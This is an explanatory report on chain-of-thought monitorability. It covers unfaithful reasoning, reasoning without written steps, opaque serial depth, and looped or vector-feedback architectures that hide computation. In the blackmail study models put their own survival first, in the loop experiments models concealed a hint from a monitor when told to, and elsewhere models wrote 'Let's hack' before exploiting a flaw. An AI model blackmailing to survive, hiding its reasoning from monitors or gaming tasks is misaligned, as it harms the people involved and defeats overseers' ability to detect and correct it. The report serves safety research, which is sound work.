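Macar and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 40 exam questions. They picked questions on which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model chose a wrong answer, such as B, more often when the prompt included a remark like "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. Then they deleted the remark from the prompt, pasted in part of that reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times.

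The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The reasoning was unfaithful as an explanation because it left out the professor's remark, but it still carried the remark's effect into runs where the prompt no longer included it. The remark seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their samples, the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had seen the professor's opinion.

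A model can also state a reason that has little effect on what it does. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that worked out how to carry out the threat had more influence, so the text was a better guide to the plan than to the motive.

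## How much can models do when they may not write their reasoning?

One way to test how much a model depends on written reasoning is to make it answer without any. The problems it can still solve show its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) capability, which roughly indicates how much planning it could do unseen. Scores rose sharply in 2026. But a model may score high by remembering answers or doing many small calculations in parallel, as well as by working through a long series of steps.

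### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually switch off the model's reasoning phase, if the developer allows it, and ask for only the answer. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the researchers told Astra to put its final answer in the first token of its reply. They also checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens, because a company's servers can generate reasoning that users never see.

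To compare problems of different kinds, researchers rate each one by how long a person would need for it. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this to mathematics, using a method that the testing organisation METR had developed for longer tasks. It fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ˢ)

where p(t) is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes, and s sets how quickly that chance falls as problems get longer. T is the *time horizon*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

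Greenblatt had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, instead of timing people. The horizon therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates. A minute of human work also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of serial computation. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes several minutes, but a circuit of constant depth can do it because most of the work can happen in parallel.

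Even a short answer can contain reasoning. In 32 tokens, a model can write "12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42", and later passes can use the 48. Code has much more room for this, since one line can store a result that later lines use. A model may also get credit for steps it never carried out, because it remembers the problem from its training data or guesses from a statistical pattern, such as answers usually being small whole numbers.

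### What written steps add on ordinary benchmarks

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush tested three open models on five standard benchmarks. GSM8K has school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH has competition problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge. HumanEval asks for short Python functions. When answering directly, the models could write up to 32 tokens on GSM8K and the multiple-choice tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With chain of thought, they could write up to 2,048.

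| Accuracy in percent, direct → with chain of thought | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| MATH | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

Written steps helped a lot in mathematics and very little on the knowledge tests. Even on MMLU, 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response, according to earlier research that Kurtulush cites.

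Without written reasoning, accuracy also fell as problems required more steps. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54 percent of the GSM8K problems with two or three steps, 18 percent of those with four to six, and only one of the 14 with seven or more. With written reasoning, it solved more than 90 percent at every length. The model has 64 layers, so its accuracy without written reasoning fell at far fewer steps than its layer count would allow in principle.

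Kurtulush describes the pattern as a serial-depth bottleneck. The idea comes from a theorem that a transformer must fail at composing functions in sequence once the text is long enough. But Kurtulush calculates that for the smallest of these Qwen models, the prompt would have to be about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens long, so the theorem can't explain failures on problems a few sentences long. Serial depth also can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K problems that need only one calculation, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 54 percent without writing its reasoning and 98 percent when it could write. Understanding the problem in one pass seems to be difficult too.

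To check for memorised answers, Kurtulush ran the models on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. The benefit of written reasoning stayed between 60 and 65 percentage points for all three models. But the largest model's score without written reasoning dropped from 40 to 30 percent, so some of its apparent ability to solve problems without writing may have come from memorised answers.

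The results for HumanEval are the hardest to interpret. With 256 tokens, a model can write a whole function and read back each line, so the test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. Explaining first lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 29 points, and Kurtulush has no explanation for this.

Scoring programs can also distort these comparisons. An early draft of the study reported that chain of thought harmed performance on the knowledge tests. The program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, so a model that went through the options in order always appeared to choose A. A leftover marker in the output also made correct code fail to run, which lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's direct score on HumanEval to 16 percent. The corrected score was 62 percent.

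### Combining facts silently

A model that answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in one pass has to identify Texas before it can look up the capital. If it stores state capitals in the weights of layer 10 but doesn't identify Texas until layer 15, it can't use the stored capital in that pass, because information can't move back to earlier layers. It would need another copy of the fact in a later layer. If it writes "Texas" first, the word enters the next pass at the first layer, and all the stored facts are available again.

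Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku can make this two-step inference. Newer models can combine more than two facts without writing out their reasoning. The informal test used several versions of the question about Belgrade's airport and a chemical element, which differed only in how they described the city.

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra, percent correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, percent correct |
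|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Each row adds a fact to recall, but the effect on accuracy varies. Astra's accuracy changed little when it had to work out that the river through Ulm is the Danube, but fell 42 points when it had to work out that Einstein was born in Ulm. Each row is based on 20 to 50 attempts at one question, so the figures are rough.

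In another pair of questions, adding facts to recall didn't lower Astra's accuracy. It always identified the famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake, even when the question described sake only as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Sol answered the two versions correctly 0 and 5 percent of the time, respectively. A very familiar association may take fewer layers to recall, or a model may have learned a shortcut across several facts at once. We therefore can't infer how many serial steps a model took from the number of hops in the question.

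The location of the facts also matters. Astra made no errors on chains of ten lookups when the prompt supplied all the links, but had trouble with chains of four or five lookups that required obscure facts. Attention can fetch something from the prompt at any layer, whereas a fact stored in the weights may be available at only a few. This probably explains some of the difference.

Repeating the question in the prompt can also help with chains of facts, which is surprising because the steps have to be done in order. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that the repeats might make the task stand out more, or that the model might make several unreliable attempts in parallel that together favour the right answer. A third possible reason is that attention runs only one way. In the question about Einstein's birthplace, the first clue the model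 needs comes at the end, so the columns over the earlier words can do little with it. In a second copy of the question, every column can use that clue. Repeating the question does not lengthen the longest path through a standard transformer, but it may let the model make better use of its layers.

### The jump in 2026

The British AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of the weakening properties is models' need to write out difficult reasoning.

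The Institute measured this with mathematics problems. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. The Institute's earlier *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at 30 minutes, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but even the lower figure is about five times the previous record.

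That work's own estimate comes from testing Astra on 37 sets of problems in mathematics, coding, puzzles and other subjects. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. Because so many scores were near perfect, they declined too little for the curve to fit well, and the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the horizon to 19 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets with near-perfect scores, instead of adding imaginary ones, gave 9 minutes.

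A reader objected that the fitted curve didn't justify assuming zero scores on the longer problems. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

A horizon is also a poor measure of what a model can do reliably. With the imaginary sets included, T is 18.7 minutes and s is about 0.55. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives t ≈ 1.5 minutes, so Astra's horizon for an 80 percent success rate is about a twelfth of T.

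The results for individual tasks differ even more. In the table, the last column gives the researchers' median estimate of each horizon.

| Without written reasoning | Astra's accuracy | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77 percent | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31 percent | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78 percent | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 70 percent | 17 seconds |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 15 percent | 15 seconds |

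Astra's horizon in competition mathematics is more than 80 times as long as in the Tower of London, a planning puzzle. A person may spend most of their time on a competition problem looking for the right idea, while a model that has seen many similar problems may recognise it at once. Such recognition helps less with the puzzles, because each one requires working out the consequences of particular moves or numbers. The 40-minute figure therefore doesn't show that Astra can do planning that would take a person 40 minutes.

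### Why better pretraining helps

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought (no-CoT reasoning), as do some changes to the architecture. The base model is the network as it stands after pretraining, and its perplexity is e^L, the number of equally likely tokens that would give a loss of L.

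The connection with perplexity makes sense because, in pretraining, a model must predict each token without first writing any notes of its own. If a text gives a problem followed directly by its answer, the model can predict the answer well only by remembering it or working it out within the forward pass. Pretraining therefore rewards such computation whenever it improves the prediction.

However, we can't tell from lower perplexity what kind of computation has improved. A model could store more facts, recognise more types of problem, run more calculations in parallel, or do each step in fewer layers. All of these would raise a no-CoT score, but only the last would let a model of the same depth follow a longer chain of dependent steps.

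OpenAI treats no-CoT capability, what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, as one of two imperfect proxies for how hard the model is to monitor. The other is controllability, the model's ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. OpenAI expects increases in both to make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it builds more intelligent systems.

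### More steps, or more work at each step?

LatentMathBench, an experiment posted on an online forum, is meant to measure serial steps more directly. A program generates a random list of calculations, and the model has to give the final value of one variable without writing anything else. One list starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and continues as follows, where // means dividing and rounding down.

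| Line | b = b − d | d = a + 1 | b = b − c | c = d − b | d = d // a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These five lines need only three serial steps, because the longest chain of dependencies runs from the first line to the third and then the fourth. The first two lines don't depend on each other, so a model can compute them at the same time. The model can also start calculating while it reads, since each line comes with a short prompt to think about the variable's new value.

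Astra was right half the time on lists about four times as long as those the next best OpenAI model in the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, could handle. GPT-4 managed lists about a seventh as long as Astra's. But the experimenter noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long, simple lists without doing all the steps. The last line in the example shows how such a shortcut could work. Dividing any whole number from 8 to 15 by 8 and rounding down gives 1, so a rough idea of d is enough.

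The experimenter therefore made two new versions. One only swaps values, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives 1 wherever they differ. These operations can produce any value, so a model can't rely on some results being more common than others. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still handled roughly three times as many steps as the others.

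A model can also shortcut a series of swaps by combining them in pairs, as with the books on the shelf. A long mixture of addition, subtraction and XOR can't be combined so simply. With only one variable, each line also depends on the line before. The experimenter considers this version the best test of purely serial calculation. Astra's lead on it is the strongest evidence here that newer models can carry out more steps in sequence.

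That doesn't show where the extra steps come from. Astra may pass through more layers, or it may need fewer layers for each step. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though outsiders dispute what its design allows. If his figure covers the full depth of computation behind the answer, a sevenfold gain in steps would mean Astra does at least 3.5 times as many steps for the same depth. Some of that gain could come from the shortcuts in the original test.

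*Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* proposes a way to separate serial from parallel work. Researchers measure how many steps of a task, such as applying the same function repeatedly, a model can do at a single token position, first with one instance of the task and then with two at once. For example, a model that can do six steps on one instance, or five on each of two, can do ten steps in total but no more than six in a chain. A model that improves only on the total can consider more options at once, but a plan with more dependent steps needs a longer chain.

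Parallel computation matters for some of Astra's scores. Adding 500 filler tokens to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. In a standard transformer, filler tokens allow more parallel computation but add no serial steps, so the model must have used the extra token positions for useful computation that did not fit in those of the original prompt.

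These gains are compatible with the ceilings of three to seven steps on star graphs, which were measured on older models. LatentMathBench gives the model every operation in the right order, but on a star graph the model also has to find the method, without help from stored knowledge about the world. Astra's short horizons on the Tower of London and chess puzzles suggest that finding the right steps is still hard for it.

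## Do new architectures move the recurrence out of sight?

In a standard transformer, only a token goes back from the top layer to the bottom, and people can read it. Some newer designs also feed back the vector from which the model chose the token. Such a model could carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing any of them down. Researchers compare designs by their opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can perform between one readable output and the next.

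### Counting steps between readable outputs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth in March 2026. They treat everything a model does in response to a prompt as one circuit and mark some points in it as interpretable, including the prompt and each generated token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of the number of weights, since otherwise a giant table of answers could replace any computation. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number.

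A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of at most nine steps. A unit in the first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by a weight and then replacing a negative result with zero. A unit in the second layer takes four, because it multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results in pairs over two rounds, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output takes three, one for multiplication and two for addition.

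Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth from circuits they can write down. The bound is 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The bound grows even more slowly with the length of the text. For the smaller model, it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps.

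### What counts as readable

These figures depend on which points count as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point, or considering what training optimised that content for.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, November 2026) turns the suggestion about training into a more specific rule. An output counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, and if the developer did not later add new kinds of output or change the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data.

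Vectors fail this test, and so do invented tokens with no human meaning, even though each token holds no more information than a word. Ordinary reasoning text passes, even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but a low depth therefore doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

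They also use more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do work that takes several in DeepMind's version. Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, compared with DeepMind's 4,490. A figure is therefore useful only when compared with others on the same scale.

For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

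where L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each vector and S the length of the text. The logarithms come from sums, because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Each layer has to do several long sums over the entries of a vector, and attention also has to add up contributions from the whole text. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives

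32 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 32 × 82 = 2,624

Doubling the width of the vectors would add 128 steps, and doubling the text would add 32. But if the model fed its top vector back to the bottom layer over 1,000 passes, the opaque path would run through all the layers on every pass, and the depth would be 2,624,000 steps.

No openly released model with ordinary written reasoning exceeds 17,000 on this scale, according to Sheffield and colleagues. One flaw in the measure is that it counts steps that can't do any reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers and uses no learned weights.

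### What each design feeds back

The table applies the formula to 32-layer versions of several designs. The figures are rough, but the differences between them are large.

| Design | What it feeds back | Opaque depth over 1,000 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The chosen token, to the bottom layer | 2,624 |
| Looped transformer, two loops | Vectors, to the bottom layer for the same token | 5,248 |
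| Recurrent Transformer | Each layer's output, to the same layer for later tokens | About 85,000 |
| Continuous chain of thought | The top vector, in place of a token | 2.6 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The top vector, along with the token | 2.6 million |

A looped transformer multiplies its depth by the number of loops, but it still has to produce a readable token after the last loop. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats only its middle layers. The number of repeats can vary, so a developer could make such a model much deeper without adding weights.

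Continuous chain of thought removes readable tokens from the reasoning. In COCONUT, the version Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model reads the question, feeds the vector from its top layer back in as the next input for a number of steps, and then writes the answer in the usual way. Instead of 1,000 tokens, there are 1,000 reasoning steps that nobody can read.

The full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text and feeds back vectors at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, compute the input for each new pass as

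uₜ = (W₁hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W₂eₜ)

where eₜ is the vector for the token just chosen and hₜ₋₁ is the top vector that produced it. W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry gets through. Someone reading the output sees normal reasoning text, but the model can also pass on results that it never wrote down.

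Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that feeding vectors back into the model adds no serial steps overall. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential passes with or without the vectors. But the model can now send a whole vector back to the bottom layer, so information can travel through all those passes without going through the text. The cache also keeps its earlier entries, so the model doesn't overwrite a single state as an RNN does.

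*The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. In a standard transformer, a layer stores keys and values computed from its input, so later tokens at that layer can draw only on what the layers below computed. The new design computes the keys and values from the layer's output instead. The model in the earlier chess example ran out of layers after move 18. With this change, layer 20 can read the position it computed for the previous move, update it and store the result for the next move, so one layer could follow a game of any length.

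Among the 300-million-parameter models that Oncescu and colleagues trained, a six-layer Recurrent Transformer reached a loss of 2.86, and the best ordinary transformer, which had 24 layers, reached 2.89. They also prove that a layer can update a state step by step, but the proof assumes that attention concentrates on the previous token, and they do not claim that training would produce this behaviour.

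*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) combines these ideas in models with up to 4 billion parameters, where each part of a layer can read the previous token's vectors from its own level and every deeper one. A model could also store vectors in memory that lasts between conversations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its opaque depth would then have no limit, because each stored result could build on earlier ones.

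### How much of the hidden path a model uses

Opaque depth sets an upper limit on what a model could do, and a model may learn in training to use only a small part of that depth. The way Wang, Cai and colleagues trained and tested their models suggests this happened to their models.

Exact training would have to go through each text one token at a time, because each input needs the vector from the previous column. The training method avoids this by running the whole text through the model several times, processing all the tokens in parallel each time. The first pass is ordinary. In each later pass, every column receives the vector that the column to its left produced in the pass before. In three passes, information can go through the feedback path at most twice. The larger models were trained with a single ordinary pass three-quarters of the time and never with more than three passes.

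The researchers then had a model generate four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, with the feedback switched on, and tried to rebuild its cache from the finished text alone. Three parallel passes recovered the stored keys and values to within about 1.2 percent, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88 percent of positions. Three passes would probably not have been enough if the model had relied on a chain of hundreds of feedback steps, so it seems to have used the feedback over only a few tokens at a time. A larger model trained on long problems with reinforcement learning might learn to use longer chains of feedback.

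Even so, the feedback helped. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens and then trained to follow instructions solved 68.1 percent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with the feedback off and 70.7 percent with it on. An extra pass over the prompt raised this to 73.1 percent. An ordinary model solved 68.4 percent after training on the same number of tokens and 70.1 percent after a trillion.

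Before that extra training, the models also tended to write shorter solutions when the feedback was on. We would expect this if they kept some intermediate results in vectors instead of writing them down. The effect was weaker in models that had learned from ordinary worked solutions or had some in the prompt. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that these examples taught the models to spell out every step again.

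### Is hidden recurrence worth the cost?

Developers will have less reason to adopt these designs if an ordinary transformer can use the same computing power equally well. In an early test, *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) compared small models that all ran the same number of layers per token, some with separate layers and others reusing a single layer.

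| Characters correct, in percent | Addition | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| One layer, repeated | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Loops within loops | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The model with loops within loops refined a hidden working state several times, used it to update its answer, and then repeated the cycle. A similar design had done very well on visual puzzles, but here it performed close to chance. The extra loops inside each token brought no reliable gain at equal compute. A simpler design that kept the two states but dropped the inner loop was among the best, so the result doesn't count against every kind of loop. The evidence is also limited because the models and tasks were tiny.

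Larger experiments from October 2026 are more favourable to loops. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models that ran their layers twice came within 0.008 of the loss of ordinary models trained with the same compute, a difference of less than 1 percent in perplexity, with 27 to 32 percent fewer weights. With 8 percent more compute, a looped model reached a lower loss than the ordinary model. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that two loops can save training compute when a model trains on a very large amount of text for its size.

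Adding loops to a model that has already been trained works less well. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compared such models with copies that had the same further training but no loops. Only the smallest model benefited. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing, even before accounting for the extra computation the loops require.

In the online discussion of *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a reader asked whether an ordinary model would do just as well as one that feeds back its top vector if both used the same training compute. One of the researchers replied that they had no conclusive results. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues made this comparison in November in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), using models of 60 to 778 million parameters.

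Training with feedback took about 1.2 times as much compute per token. When text was plentiful and both kinds of model were the same size, feedback still reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by up to 48 percent, but it increased the compute needed by 8 percent when text was scarce. According to the curve Huang and colleagues fitted, feedback was equivalent to making the model 1.10 to 1.19 times as large, but took 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute to train. Using the extra compute to train a larger ordinary model therefore worked slightly better.

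However, that larger model takes more compute each time it runs. A developer who expects to generate a lot of text, or who is short of training text, may prefer a smaller model with feedback. Huang and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict ordinary text, so we can't tell from their results how much feedback would help with tasks that need many dependent steps, where theory suggests it should matter most.

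### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Unconfirmed press reports say that Astra runs its layers more than once, which could be one reason. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

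The press reports and Pachocki's statement could both be true. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 separate layers once, so a looped model doesn't have to be unusually deep. Sheffield and colleagues say that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

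A developer could use loops to double a model's depth in one release, and even that would be much faster than past growth. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if this continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will increase by about 22 percent a year, doubling in three to four years.

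How much doubling the depth helps depends on the task. If each step of a plan takes a fixed number of layers, twice the depth allows twice as many steps. Where parallel doubling works, the gain could in theory be far greater, though the number of tokens would set a tighter limit.

Critics are more concerned about what loops might do to the KV cache. If each loop has its own cache, it reads only what that same loop stored for earlier tokens. Information still moves only up through the layers and right to later tokens, and the depth per token is fixed. But separate caches use more memory, so a developer might let the loops share one. At a new token, the first loop could then read what the last loop had stored for the previous token and pass it up through the layers. The last loop could store an improved version for the first loop to read at the next token.

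Sharing the cache would thus let results from late in the computation feed into an early stage without going through the text. With two loops of 32 layers, each new token could add about 32 layers to the path. Over 1,000 tokens, the opaque depth would be about 2.6 million, the same as with full-bandwidth feedback. Geiping and colleagues had already proposed a version of their looped model with a shared cache, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm that its depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text. In September, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that this could undermine the case for relying on written reasoning.

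Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of this applies to Astra, because the company has not disclosed how many layers the model has, whether or how many times it repeats them, or whether the loops share a cache. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers.

Pachocki's sentence is also unclear about what he counted. If he meant the longest path between readable tokens, his statement rules out both a shared cache and feedback of the top vector, since either would exceed a factor of two within a few tokens. If he meant only the layers a single token passes through, both remain possible. Some critics therefore want developers to publish such figures in a standard form.

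Sheffield and colleagues also worry that, although moving to models that reason in vectors may take a lot of research, a developer who has them may find it easy to let many copies exchange vectors instead of written messages.

Astra's architecture may also have little to do with the problem. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing, and better pretraining lets it do more in a single pass. Its high scores without written reasoning would fit either explanation.

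### Testing more loops in the same model

Researchers can separate the effect of loops from that of general ability by changing only the number of loops. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) did this in October in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using Ouro, a family of looped reasoning models from the Chinese company ByteDance. Ouro runs its layers four times per token by default, but users can change this number. The larger of the two models they tested has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so a token passes through 192 layers with four loops and 384 with eight.

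In five of their eight tasks, the prompt gave the right answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. In the stress tests, the researchers also told the model to hide the influence of this information. Another language model then read the reasoning and flagged cases where it showed that the information had contributed to the answer.

A model may be able to solve a problem without the hint, so the monitor should not have to flag every correct answer. Let A₁ be the model's accuracy with the hint and A₀ its accuracy without it. The share of correct answers that must be due to the hint is at least

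R = (A₁ − A₀) / A₁

If the monitor flags a share F of the correct answers, the monitorability score is F/R, capped at 1. For example, if a model is right 80 percent of the time with the hint and 40 percent without it, R is 0.5. A monitor that flags 30 percent of the correct answers scores 0.6.

In the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, going from four loops to eight lowered the score on three of the eight tasks when the prompt included an instruction not to reveal the hint.

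| In percent | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 loops | Correct answers, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78 | 42 | 54 | 49 |
| Science | 41 | 24 | 52 | 59 |
| Engineering | 54 | 44 | 64 | 57 |

On the other five tasks, the scores for the written reasoning stayed fairly stable. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning, so neither explains the declines.

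In one puzzle, the model had to match five students with five chapters of a philosophy book, and the prompt included a warning that a monitor would look for signs of the user's guess. With four loops, the model repeatedly mentioned the guess in its reasoning and considered how to reach the answer without relying on it. With six loops, it mentioned the guess less often and used it to check its work. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

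This is evidence that more loops can make it easier for a model to keep something out of its text when told to, but it is weaker evidence about planning. Leaving out a hint takes few serial steps, and the extra loops did not noticeably improve the models' overall accuracy, so there is no sign that the models used the added depth for longer reasoning. Eight loops is also twice the normal setting for these models, which may have affected their writing in other ways.

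Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always uses two loops, with six models without loops of similar size or depth. When the models were told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige had an average monitorability score of 79 percent, while the others ranged from 66 to 79 percent. Looping does not automatically make a model harder to monitor. But the models also differed in training and abilities, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

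## Where would dangerous planning show up, and what could monitoring see?

An overseer looking for a harmful plan can examine the text a model writes, the actions it takes and its activations. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well such evidence shows what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI could in principle monitor only actions or activations, but so far it has also relied on reading chains of thought.

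### The argument that dangerous plans must be written

The case that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025 for reading chains of thought has three premises:

1. The most severe harms require long serial reasoning.
2. A transformer can't carry out long serial reasoning without writing some of it down.
3. People or other AI systems can read what it writes.

If all of these are true, a model that works out how to cause severe harm must leave some of its reasoning where a monitor could find it. The developer could then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

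Korbak and colleagues' examples of severe harm include sabotage and a model copying its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. Both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, which require working memory for intermediate results. The premise about writing follows from the design of the transformer, whose later layers can pass information to earlier ones only through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this premise precise with the concept of opaque serial depth. The premise about reading is an observation about current models, which tend to use words much as people do because they learn from human text in pretraining.

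The argument covers only reasoning that a model has to write. Models also write out reasoning they could do silently, as DeepSeek-R1 did on questions that mostly tested recall. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, rather than a necessity, to think out loud. Monitors can still benefit from it, and models have written remarks such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But a model could lose this habit without becoming less capable, so when it doesn't need to write out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that it is harmless. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of monitoring's past success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit.

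Models' habit of reasoning openly seems easy to disrupt. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in a different style. The training did not reward concealment, but the models' reasoning revealed less to a monitor afterwards.

### Which harms need a long plan?

Some harmful acts take very few serial steps. If a model can approve payments or delete files, a single token may be enough to do damage, and one forward pass provides ample computation for the decision. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect more cases where they don't as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. The harm a short plan can do depends largely on what the model has access to.

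A model may also need little reasoning to carry out a long series of steps that it learned in training. The transformers in the ALPINE study could reproduce routes stored in their weights without much search, and a model might likewise repeat a procedure it has often read about. It would probably have to reason once something unexpected happened, because a memorised routine doesn't cover every obstacle.

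The boundary between short and long plans is also moving. Korbak and colleagues warn that as models do more in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning show that this can happen quickly, although its low scores on planning puzzles suggest that the change is slower for planning than for mathematics.

### Can anyone read the text that a model needs?

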